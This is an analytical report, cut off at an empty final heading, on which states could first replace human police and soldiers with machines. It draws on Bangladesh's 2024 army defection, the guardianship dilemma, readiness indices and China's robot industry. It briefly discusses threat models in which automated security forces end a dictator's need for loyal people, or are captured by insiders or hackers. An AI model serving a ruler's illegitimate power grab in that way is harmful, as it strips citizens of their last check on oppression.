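# Which States Are Positioned to Automate Internal Security First

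## What would it take to run internal security without human enforcers?

Internal security is the work a state does to keep order and to protect its government against its own population. Its enforcers are the people who do this work, from traffic officers to riot soldiers, in the police, paramilitary forces, secret services and sometimes the army. Governments have long given enforcers machines, and cameras now read number plates, software matches faces against a register, and drones follow crowds. Whether machines could take over the rest of the job, and which states could get there first, matters most for undemocratic governments, because an unpopular dictator needs people who are willing to arrest the opposition, whereas an unpopular elected government can lose an election and leave.

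The need for human enforcers limits what a dictator can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over their own institutions as AI spreads, describes two ways this limit works. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces can overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. Defection covers both refusing orders and joining the opposition. Most enforcers obey most of the time, but a ruler who suspects that the troops will not fire has a reason not to give the order.

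### Defection in Bangladesh, 2024

In June 2024 a court in Bangladesh reinstated a rule reserving 30 percent of public jobs for descendants of people who fought for the country's independence. Students protested, and the government of Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for fifteen years, tried to break the protests by force. The fullest account, *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), draws on more than 260 interviews, some with former senior officials.

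The government first relied on the ruling party's student wing, then on the police, then on two paramilitary forces, the Rapid Action Battalion and the Border Guard. From 19 July the police and both paramilitary forces fired live ammunition into crowds. By its own count, the Rapid Action Battalion also fired 738 tear gas shells and 747 sound and stun grenades from helicopters. The protests continued, and Hasina then imposed a curfew from 20 July and put 27,000 soldiers on the streets.

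Some soldiers fired at protesters that same day, but the army mostly stood behind the police. A former senior official told OHCHR that the army's primary role was to "boost the courage of the security forces at the forefront". Many junior and mid-level officers were reluctant from the start. One commander ordered his subordinates to shoot only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold their fire. Officers also had a career reason for caution, because the UN excludes soldiers from its peacekeeping missions if it reasonably believes they have violated human rights. On 3 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, called a large meeting of officers, and several told him they did not want to shoot at their compatriots.

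Accounts of the next night differ. According to OHCHR, the general and other commanders assured Hasina late on 4 August that they could hold the capital, Dhaka, and agreed on a plan to block a mass march the following day, by force if necessary. Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal reported for Reuters that the general and his commanders decided that evening not to fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, and that the general told Hasina's office (*Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*, 2024). Their sources were two serving officers and an Indian official. OHCHR never met the army's senior leaders. Perhaps the general told the prime minister one thing and his commanders another, or changed his mind within hours. Officers who spoke after the government fell also had good reason to say the refusal came early.

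The events of 5 August are clearer. Hundreds of thousands of people marched on central Dhaka. The police shot at them in many places, while the army and the Border Guard largely let them pass. But in at least one place, outside the Jamuna Future Park shopping centre, soldiers fired some 20 to 25 rounds and shot a man in the head. In the late morning the general told Hasina that the army could not keep the crowd from her residence, and at about 2 p.m. she left Dhaka by helicopter. OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people died in the three weeks of protest.

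Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh fell while the police were still shooting. She had lost the army, their reserve, and the soldiers did not need to mutiny because not acting was enough. A government that wanted machines to protect it from a similar collapse would have to mechanise this reserve, rather than routine tasks such as issuing traffic fines, and the reserve is about the hardest part of internal security to mechanise.

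### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a small model to conclude against the usual view that the problem is worst when danger forces the ruler to build up the army.

In the model, a ruler chooses a general of competence θ and gives him resources m. The general beats an opponent with resources x with probability θm/(θm + x), where x is 1 for the ruler and T for a threat from outside the government, whether an invading army or a popular uprising. Call his chance of beating the ruler P and his chance of beating the threat Q. A loyal general who beats the threat keeps b, his share of the existing order, which lies between 0 and 1. A general who stages a coup loses c whatever the outcome, and wins the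 full prize of 1 only if he defeats the ruler and then the threat. Loyalty is therefore worth bQ to him and a coup is worth PQ − c, so he rebels only if (P − b)Q is greater than c.

As an invented example, let θ = 1, m = 2, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so that P is two in three. With a small threat, T = 1, Q is also two in three and (P − b)Q is about 0.24, which is above c, so the general gains from a coup. With a large threat, T = 8, Q falls to 0.2 and the product to about 0.07, which is below c, so the general stays loyal because he would probably soon lose power to the threat. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the danger comes from uncertainty: if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, a ruler who arms him against a large uprising may have equipped him for a coup when the uprising turns out to be small.

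Bangladesh fits this model badly, since the threat there was grave and the army deserted the government anyway. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) adds a possibility the model omits, that an army can be disloyal by not stopping an uprising as well as by staging a coup. A competent army can often stand aside because it expects to survive the change of government intact. In Paine's account, only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite keeps such an army loyal. The Bangladeshi protesters did not pose that threat to the generals. Some of the crowd at Jamuna Future Park chanted for a military government, and on 6 August the army leadership accepted the students' choice of an interim leader.

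Rulers usually respond to the dilemma with coup-proofing, arranging the security forces so that they cannot easily overthrow the government. One method is to balance the army with presidential guards and militarised police outside its command. Coups succeed less often against rulers who do this, according to *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, a Duck of Minerva feature on the work of the political scientist Erica De Bruin. The method protects less well against forces that merely stand aside, as the Border Guard and the army both did in Dhaka. Much of a machine's appeal to a ruler is that it has no stake in the existing order to weigh against the prospect of a larger one, although the people who command, program and repair it still do.

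### Sensing, deciding and acting

Any act of enforcement involves sensing (finding out who is doing what, and where), deciding (judging whether it breaks a rule or endangers the government, and choosing a response) and acting (imposing the consequence). Machines are better at some of these than others.

As of late 2026, automated systems are strongest at sensing. Cameras and software can identify vehicles and faces, though masks, darkness and dense crowds still cause errors. Language models can read more messages in a day than a secret service's staff could read in years.

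Decisions are easy to automate when the rule is simple and a mistake does little harm, as with a speed limit. Picking out future rebels is much harder because there are so few of them. Suppose a city of ten million contains 1,000 protest organisers, and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will flag 990 organisers and nearly 100,000 other residents, so about one in a hundred people flagged will be an organiser. Somebody then has to review the list, unless the government is willing to punish everyone on it, as some might be.

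Enforcement is much easier to automate when it acts on records than when it acts on bodies. A computer can take money from an account, cancel a ticket or keep a gate shut. But no machine in police service, including the patrol robots that Chinese police have tried out, can reliably chase a person up a staircase, hold him without injuring him badly, search him and bring him to a cell. Killing a person is technically much easier for a machine than arresting him. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, shows this contrast in the examples it gives respondents. Its policing examples are face recognition, crime prediction and the flagging of suspicious behaviour, which all involve sensing or deciding, while its warfare examples include attack drones that can operate with little or no human oversight.

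Three tasks make it possible to compare states:

- Routine enforcement is the detection and punishment of minor or listed offences by a fine, a warning, a blocked service or a closed gate.
- Arrest means physically finding, stopping and holding a person.
- Crowd suppression means dispersing or defeating a mass protest by force.

Routine enforcement is the easiest to automate because much of it is work on records. Arrest requires physical skill that machines lack. Machines can already deliver gas, noise and bullets from a distance to suppress crowds, but the Bangladeshi helicopters delivered a lot of gas and noise without clearing the streets. Holding a road or a square against people who keep coming back is a different task, which a government prepared to kill very large numbers of people would find easier.

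### Assistance, remote operation and replacement

A machine replaces an enforcer only if the task no longer needs one. A camera that locates a wanted man for a patrol is assisting, however sophisticated its software, because officers still have to make the arrest. Remote operation falls between assistance and replacement, since a machine acts on the spot while a person elsewhere controls it.

A speeding fine shows how far automation can replace enforcers. A roadside camera measures the speed and photographs the plate, a computer finds the owner and works out the penalty, and the owner gets a message and pays by phone. No enforcer takes part unless the law requires an officer to check the photograph. If the owner ignores the message, the computer can add a surcharge, refuse to renew the car's registration or, if the law and the banks allow it, deduct the money. But if the plates are false,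 or the owner keeps no money in a bank and keeps driving without registration, someone has to go and take the car. That person may be needed for only one fine in several hundred, but drivers pay the others partly because they know someone could come. A state can need enforcers less often by tying more of daily life to accounts it can block, though it is hard to see how it could do without them entirely.

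Remote operation still requires people, but it may give a ruler who fears defection much of what replacing them would. A reader commenting on a 2016 post by the political scientist Heather Roff on the blog Duck of Minerva supposed that riot-control robots would need a good deal of human supervision. But the operators could be fewer than riot police and more closely monitored through digital records, and they could work from a handful of sites where a few armed loyalists kept many unarmed operators in line. If one operator could run ten machines, and each machine did the work of one soldier, Hasina would have needed 2,700 reliable people instead of 27,000, and could have chosen them for loyalty far more carefully. The operators would also work indoors, away from the crowds. A retired Bangladeshi brigadier told Paul and colleagues that the troops' unease had probably put pressure on the army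 chief, "because the troops are out and they are seeing what is happening."

But ten machines also need charging, loading and repair, and the crews who do that work can refuse too. Operators still see the crowd through their cameras, and nobody has tested how much less it would trouble them to act against their own compatriots from a screen than in the street.

### How writers on AI state the concern

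The worry that rulers could do without human enforcers predates the technology. In a passage from "On Violence", quoted at the start of Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Hannah Arendt argued that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers, and that only robot soldiers could free him from needing people. Roff's post grounded this idea in the political science argument that leaders survive by rewarding the coalition that keeps them in power. A leader who could use machines to oppress people cheaply might intimidate that coalition instead of rewarding it.

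Recent AI literature applies the same argument to systems that might replace human enforcers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that dictators today rely on supporters who can abandon them, and that a totally loyal police and military force of drones and robots would end this reliance. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of work on how a small group could seize power, extends the point to civil servants and the wider workforce. Kulveit and colleagues, who are also concerned with democracies, compare an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue, because both need their citizens less and so have less reason to listen to them. They also expect better surveillance and prediction to weaken protest and revolution, the population's last resort. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the main concern about autonomous weapons for Dario Amodei,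 the head of the AI company Anthropic, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

All of this depends on machines that obey only the ruler, and that condition may not hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that insiders, hackers or the company that built an automated army might take it over. The ruler would then face the guardianship dilemma again, with engineers in place of generals. Developers might also train systems to refuse some orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's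 general-access models and not all of its specialised ones, and a government that trains its own system can leave the refusal out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises as an open question whether a military AI that controls dangerous weapons can allow for human disobedience at all.

No state has yet replaced its human enforcers. In many countries, including democracies, some routine enforcement runs without them until somebody refuses to comply, but people still make arrests and face crowds. For now, states differ in how well positioned they are to automate, which depends on whether they can build or buy the machines, whether they hold the data to direct them, how large a population they have to control, and whether any law or court stands in the way.

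## How can a state's readiness be measured?

Readiness, meaning how able and free a state is to replace its enforcers with machines, has no standard measure. It depends on at least five factors: access to machines, money, sensing and data, freedom from legal restraint, and the size of the task. Researchers have published figures relevant to each factor, but they collected them for other purposes, and some are years old.

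### Access to machines

The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots operating per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, publishes it every year. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) reports the newest figures, which are for 2025. South Korea leads with 1,066, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. The United States has 323, and China ranks 19th with 193.

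Robot density, the number of robots relative to factory workers, can change a lot even when the number of robots doesn't. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, about level with Germany and Japan. The federation's next set of figures, *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* (April 2026), ranked China 22nd. The federation had switched to updated labour statistics from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which lowered China's density by raising the count of factory workers. China still had around 2 million industrial robots, about 4.5 times as many as Japan. By contrast, Singapore has a high density with a modest number of robots because it has so few factory workers.

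Total robot installations are a better indicator of what a country's industry could supply. According to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world's total, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States.

Even the totals leave out the machines used for internal security. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an automated, reprogrammable machine that can move in three or more directions and works in an industrial setting. This definition includes welding arms but excludes police drones and street cameras. The figures are therefore indirect evidence, based on the assumption that a country with many factory robots has engineers and suppliers who could switch to security machines.

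They also measure industry, but readiness depends on access to technology. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein 2019) describes how a Malaysian police auxiliary force and the government of Zimbabwe both arranged in 2018 to get face recognition from Chinese companies, so neither country had to develop it. Manufacturing countries depend on imports too, as the title of a 2026 Business Times article, *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China*, suggests.

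### Money

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the obvious measure of a state's money, but total GDP and GDP per head rank Qatar and China in opposite order. Knoema, a data service, puts Qatar's GDP per head at $80,196 in 2023, roughly six times China's. But Qatar's total GDP was $213 billion, and China's is more than eighty times larger.

Total GDP matters more for inventing a system, because designing a robot or training a model costs about the same whether the police want fifty copies or fifty thousand. GDP per head matters more for equipping a police force with existing products, because the number of enforcers tends to grow with the population. Wages also tend to be higher in rich countries, so the government saves more for each enforcer it replaces with a machine.

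GDP does not measure how much of a country's income the ruler controls. A monarch with oil revenue and no real parliament can spend on police robots more freely than a president with a hostile legislature. Security budgets would be a better guide, but many governments keep them secret. Published military spending is a poor substitute because it includes weapons for foreign wars and mostly leaves out the police.

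### Sensing and data

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compiled the best-known index of state surveillance. His 2019 edition found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. The 2022 edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, counted 97 of 179. Of those 97, 78 had public face recognition, 69 had "smart policing" software, 38 monitored social media and 64 had safe city systems, which are packages of cameras, software and a command centre sold to a city or police force.

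Feldstein's index records whether public sources document a technology in a country, but it does not measure how many cameras there are or how well they work. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from IPVM, a trade publication that tests surveillance equipment, found that the 2019 edition both undercounted and overcounted AI surveillance. The index missed many countries, because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was selling cameras with AI in nearly every country. It also counted ordinary cameras as AI, and one of its sources for China was a 2009 case study of simple network cameras.

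Feldstein removed the sources that IPVM had shown to be wrong. He also replied that he wanted to document use at scale, such as a thousand face recognition cameras in a capital city linked to an operations centre, rather than a few cameras that a police department had bought. Scale is the right thing to look for when asking whether machines could replace enforcers. But a method that relies on published documents will always be biased towards finding surveillance where companies advertise their contracts and journalists can report on them.

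The index, which Feldstein last updated in March 2022, also predates the wide availability of language models that can read private messages in bulk. And none of its four categories covers government records. A state with excellent cameras but poor registers of vehicles and their owners would still have to send someone to find a speeding driver.

### Freedom from legal restraint

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks country experts to rate political institutions and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its rule-of-law index covers whether officials obey the law and whether they enforce it predictably and impartially. A low score doesn't reliably indicate high readiness, because the index mixes restraint with competence. A government whose officials take bribes and ignore their own rules may be free to automate but unable to do it well. V-Dem's narrower index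 of judicial constraints on the executive is more suitable, because it measures whether the government respects the constitution and complies with court rulings.

Some rule-of-law rankings also count public order. Unipath, a military magazine, reported that the United Arab Emirates ranked 10th in the world on the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, above Germany, Canada and Austria. The magazine described the index as measuring threats to public order such as crime and political violence, so the high rank probably reflects public safety. The rank is not evidence that an Emirati court would stop the police from using an automated system.

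National scores can also mislead about particular systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems from conception to use, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. Sania, Ziosi and Barez had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government. Staff sometimes ignored the human checks that the rules required, and systems under security or military agencies often had no formal oversight. Six hand-picked cases cannot show how common this is. But internal security is exactly the area in which a country with strong courts may exempt its own agencies, and a national average would hide the exemption.

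### Size of the task

The size of the task depends on how many people a state polices, over how much territory, and with how many enforcers. The standard comparison is police officers per 100,000 people, taken from a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) survey of governments. According to UNODC's *Access and Functioning of Justice* (2026), national officials compile the answers and UNODC checks them against other sources.

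Data on police numbers are incomplete. The series in Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023) stops in 2015 and includes different countries in different years. *Russia is the most heavily policed country in the world* (Washtell, 2014) ranks Russia first in UN figures, with 564.6 officers per 100,000 people, but the figures omit Belarus, North Korea and Uzbekistan, any of which may have had a higher rate. More recently, GroundUp's *How the size of South Africa's police force compares to other countries* put South Africa below China, the United States and France, but above India, Kenya and Nigeria. A low figure may therefore mean that a government cannot afford more police, rather than that it has little need for them.

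The definition is a bigger problem for this purpose. The United Nations' 2003 manual on criminal justice statistics counts staff of public agencies whose main functions are preventing and investigating crime and catching suspects. Such a count would exclude the soldiers whose defection brought down Sheikh Hasina.

Countries with the same number of officers per person can also have very different numbers to replace. At Russia's 2014 rate, Russia would have about 800,000 officers and Qatar about 17,000. A larger country usually has more money to replace them, so a score for size can partly repeat the score for money. But a larger territory adds a separate cost, because drones need somewhere nearby to charge and robots need someone nearby to repair them. Qatar could cover its whole inhabited area from a few depots, while even hundreds would not be enough for Russia.

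In the table, the robot figures come from Evertiq and those for Qatar from Knoema. The other figures for GDP, population and area are approximate.

| State | Industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 | GDP per head, 2023 (thousand dollars) | Population (millions) | Area (thousand sq km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 193 | 13 | 1,400 | 9,600 |
| United States | 323 | 82 | 340 | 9,800 |
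| Russia | – | 14 | 145 | 17,100 |
| Iran | – | 5 | 90 | 1,650 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 35 | 35 | 2,150 |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 50 | 11 | 84 |
| Qatar | – | 80 | 3.1 | 11 |
| Israel | – | 50 | 10 | 22 |

Six states have a dash because the federation's recent announcements give no robot density for them. Israel's task is larger than its row shows, since Israeli forces also control territory where several million Palestinians live.

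### Why a government AI index is a poor shortcut

The 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British think tank Oxford Insights, ranks 195 governments. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Tops MENA in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reported that Saudi Arabia came first in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026), the new edition assesses how well a state can use AI for long-term public benefit. This is a different kind of readiness from readiness to automate internal security.

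Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking* lists the state's capacity to make AI policy and its system of oversight among the index's six groups of criteria. Egypt scored 100 for policy capacity, the same as Britain and Australia, but only 57.5 overall, which put it in 51st place according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. A written AI strategy does little to help a state deploy robots on its streets. Good oversight counts against readiness in the sense used here, because it gives someone the power to stop the police. The index's separate scores for infrastructure and adoption are therefore more useful than its total.

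### How the factors combine

Even with perfect data, the ranking would depend on how one combines the factors. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1. A higher score always means greater readiness, so a state with a smaller task gets a higher score for size.

| Factor | Large industrial autocracy | Small rich monarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Access to machines | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Money | 0.7 | 0.9 |
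| Sensing and data | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Freedom from legal restraint | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Size of the task | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Weakest factor | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two states have the same average score. If each is scored by its weakest factor instead, the large state leads by 0.3 to 0.2, because the monarchy makes almost no machines of its own.

Now suppose the monarchy can import machines, which raises its first score from 0.2 to 0.7. Its average rises to 0.84 and its lowest score to 0.7, so it leads under both rules. Any first score above 0.3 would put it ahead on both. The ranking therefore depends on whether a state can buy machines abroad and whether strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another.

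Averaging a state's scores on different factors assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for money and machines, since a rich state can buy machines it does not make, as long as someone will sell them. It is less reasonable for data and machines, because a thousand patrol robots are of little use for finding a wanted man if nobody has a photograph of him. In that case, the lowest score is a better guide than the average.

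But the weakest-factor rule underrates large states. The large autocracy's low score is for size, yet it does not have to automate the whole country at once. It could start with the capital, where a mass protest is most dangerous to the government, and leave the provinces to human police for decades. Whether that would make it "first" depends on whether we compare cities or countries.

The weights should also change with the task. Routine enforcement needs cameras and registers but hardly any mobile robots, so a state with few of them could still score well on it. Arrest and crowd suppression depend much more on access to robots. A single score for each state would hide this difference.

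### The ruler's wishes and trust

No index measures whether a ruler wants to automate. A ruler whose troops have always obeyed has little reason to pay for replacements, and may prefer to keep a large police force because it gives jobs to loyal families. Police chiefs also have reason to resist, since they would lose staff and influence. A ruler may also want machines too late to get them. Hasina had an urgent reason to want them by the first days of August 2024, but no government could have bought and tested a force of them before 5 August.

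Whether a ruler trusts machines over men is even harder to observe. He may have known his guard commander for thirty years, or be his cousin, but have no way to check what a foreign company has put into its software. MacAskill and Moorhouse's warning about the takeover of an automated army applies most strongly to a state that imports everything. Purchases and trials give some evidence of what a ruler trusts, but a government can buy robots for display and still rely on the ruler's relatives in a crisis.

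## Can China build the machines?

A ruler who distrusts imported machines needs a domestic industry, and China has the largest. Its companies lead the world in nearly every kind of machine an automated police force would use, but no one, in China or elsewhere, can yet make a robot that reliably arrests people.

### Robots, drones, cameras and parts

By the International Federation of Robotics' count, Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025, a little over half. Japanese factories installed 36,219 robots from all suppliers. The comparison somewhat understates Japan's robot production, because Japan exports most of the robots it makes.

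The humanoid robot business is much smaller but growing fast. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Companies worldwide shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of the 2026 total, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

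Other counts for the same six months are higher. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one research firm's figure of more than 22,000 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 from China alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000. The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid. The company PrimeBOT, for example, went from its 5,000th to its 10,000th "personal robot" in two weeks (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). Including consumer products like these could change a national total by a lot.

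China also leads in the other machines and in most of the parts. The figures below are approximate and mostly describe 2024 and 2025. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light. Robot motors need strong permanent magnets.

| Machine or part | China | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | Unitree sold more than 20,000 in 2024, over half the world's total | Boston Dynamics (US) has about 2,000 of its Spot robots in service |
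| Small drones | DJI has 70 percent or more of the civilian market | Skydio (US) stopped selling to consumers in 2023 |
| Security cameras | Hikvision had revenue of about 92 billion yuan in 2024 | Hanwha Vision (South Korea) had less than a tenth of that |
| Electric car batteries | CATL and BYD supply over half the world's total | South Korea's three big makers supply under a fifth |
| Lidar for cars | Chinese companies have most of the market | Luminar (US) filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 |
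| Permanent magnets | About 90 percent of world output | Japan makes most of the rest |

Much of China's strength in robotics comes from electric cars, whose batteries, cameras and lidar also work in robots. These shared parts make Chinese robots cheap. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 humanoid at about €11,650, compared with about €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus, but the G1 is the size of a child, so the two robots are not really equivalent.

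China's main gap in parts is precision components. One German and two Japanese companies make 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning. MERICS cites a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in motors, screws, sensors and other key components, in which Japan gets an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

### AGIBOT's 15,000 robots

AGIBOT, a Shanghai company, is the largest maker of humanoids. It made 15,000 robots between its founding in February 2023 and June 2026 (AGIBOT, 2026). *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026), an article on the city's website, states that the company "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June, which could be misread as one month's output. *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，国产人形机器人形成先发优势* (叶, 2026), a Shanghai newspaper report, gives the earlier totals as six prototypes by the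 end of 2023, 1,000 robots by January 2025, 5,000 by that December and 10,000 by March 2026. AGIBOT has therefore recently been making about 5,000 a quarter.

Most of these robots look less like a police officer than the word "humanoid" suggests. Gasgoo's *First 200 Robots Officially Roll Off Line at AgiBo's Southwest Embodied* (2026) breaks down the first 10,000 or so: 2,126 (about one in five) were full-size robots with legs, 5,008 were from a half-size series, and 2,909 were from a series that has arms but moves on wheels. The 15,000th, a wheeled model, went to a tablet factory.

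### Chips and export controls

Most large Chinese robot companies depend on Nvidia, the American chip company. They use its software to train robots in simulation, where a virtual robot can fall thousands of times without damaging real hardware. Their robots also contain Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that process sensor data and run the AI model. According to MERICS, UBTECH, Unitree and AGIBOT were among the first companies to receive the newest Jetson version.

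American export controls mainly target the chips that data centres use to train large AI models. According to MERICS, Jetson modules have not been a focus because they have relatively little memory bandwidth and cannot be connected to other chips. The controls have therefore done more to stop Chinese companies from training the best models than from putting computers in robots. Jetson modules could become a focus as they grow more powerful. Policy on data centre chips has also moved back and forth. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, while still refusing them for the newer Blackwell generation.

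Zhan Kun, who runs AGIBOT's supply chain, told an interviewer for the Shanghai Municipal Government that chip supply was a major challenge. The company is looking for several suppliers and developing critical parts itself. A complete American chip ban would probably delay new humanoids by some years but would not stop the ones already in service.

It would matter even less for cameras, which need much simpler chips. The United States put Hikvision and Dahua on a trade blacklist in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and they are still the world's two largest makers of security cameras. China can also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's Optimus.

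### From waving to restraining

Videos of humanoids dancing and kickboxing are poor evidence that they could arrest someone. MERICS warns that the robots in these videos rarely act on their own, because engineers either program the movements in advance or control them remotely. In a programmed dance, the robot has to keep its balance on a still floor, and nobody interferes with it.

Factory work is better evidence of what robots can do unaided. In June 2026, eight of AGIBOT's wheeled robots spent six days testing tablets on a production line in Nanchang. They handled more than 17,500 tablets with a success rate of 99.99 percent, Ye reported. But the first workstation had taken about four months to set up. The tablets were also all the same shape, which made them easier to handle than people who try to get away.

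A person resisting arrest is far harder to handle. The robot would have to catch an arm that is pulling away, stay upright while someone shoves it, and keep adjusting its grip to hold the wrist without breaking it. Many current models are too small or weak. Unitree's G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, roughly half as much as an adult. The K2, an industrial humanoid from the Chinese company Kepler, can carry up to 30 kilograms. A stronger robot could hold a person down, but its mistakes would do more damage.

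Engineers also lack the data to train robots for this. Recordings of touch and movement are scarce for robots in general, and almost nobody has recorded violent struggles through a robot's sensors. Simulation might supply some of the missing data if it could model how frightened people fight back. Remote operation would help with judgement, but the operator would still have to use the robot's clumsy hands. AI is improving quickly enough that these problems might be solved within a few years, but no Chinese company has shown that it has solved them.

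### How the state creates demand

Humanoids are still a bad investment for most private buyers. The brokerage Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, calculates that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year would be commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, because it would pay for itself in two years. The average price is between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan. The robots also do not yet replace a whole worker. MERICS's *UBTech* (2026) reports that UBTECH, a large manufacturer in Shenzhen, admitted in January 2026 that its newest model, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a person.

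The government is helping the industry through this stage. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes robotics as central to industrial policy in the 2026–2030 five-year plan. A national venture capital fund and three regional ones have 1 trillion yuan to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects, and some offer discounts on humanoids. Most of these policies concern factories and economic growth, but MERICS also counts domestic security among the state's reasons for supporting robotics, and expects companies to find it harder to avoid ties with the police and the army.

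Data collection centres are another source of demand. Their staff put robots through everyday tasks to produce the training data that the industry lacks. In 2025 UBTECH won three contracts for such centres, which make up about half of the 1.1 billion yuan of orders it had received for its Walker robots by late November. UBTECH (2025) announced one worth 159 million yuan from a centre in Zigong, and TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) reported one worth 126 million for a centre in the Guangxi region. The third, worth 264 million, became famous as the border contract.

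### UBTECH's border contract

The border contract, worth about $37 million, is weaker evidence of automated policing than its nickname suggests. The buyer was a robot testing centre in Fangchenggang, a city in Guangxi near Vietnam, not the border police. According to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* (2025), the money was for a data collection and testing centre and an AI education project, with Walker S2 robots due for delivery in December 2025. The Star's *Humanoid robots to guide crowds at border crossings* (2025) reported that the centre would test several uses, including border management, logistics and factory patrols.

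None of the announced border duties involved force, and all of them count as assistance in the terms used here. IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public* listed guiding queues, directing vehicles, answering travellers' questions and checking the numbers and seals on containers. Some robots would also patrol corridors, watch the crowd and alert human officials if someone needed to step in.

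Nobody has published the number of robots ordered, but UBTECH's sales give a rough upper limit. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), the company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, or about 760,000 yuan each. At that price, 264 million yuan would buy about 350 robots, and fewer once the education project and other equipment are paid for.

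Accounts of what happened next conflict. *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (Wojciechowska, 2026), published on a Polish technology site in July 2026, reported that the robots had started work at the crossing. The best direct evidence is 新华网's *活力中国调研行丨广西防城港* (2026), a set of photographs from October by the state news agency Xinhua. They show staff in Fangchenggang collecting data with humanoids. At the education centre, other robots dance for guests, carry objects, play chess and shake hands with children. One changes its own battery, a selling point of the Walker S2, although the captions do not name the manufacturer. The photographs show that the centre is open and has humanoids, but they show none of them at the border.

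Other parts of the frontier were at an even earlier stage. 界面新闻's *国家人工智能应用中试基地（具身智能）推进赋能边境巡防试点建设* (2026) reported that on 13 October 2026 a national robot testing base in Hangzhou agreed with the governments of Ruili and Zhenkang, in Yunnan on the Myanmar border, to set up border patrol pilots. If humanoids were already doing useful patrol work in Guangxi, Yunnan would probably be copying it instead of starting its own pilots.

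### Output against the size of the task

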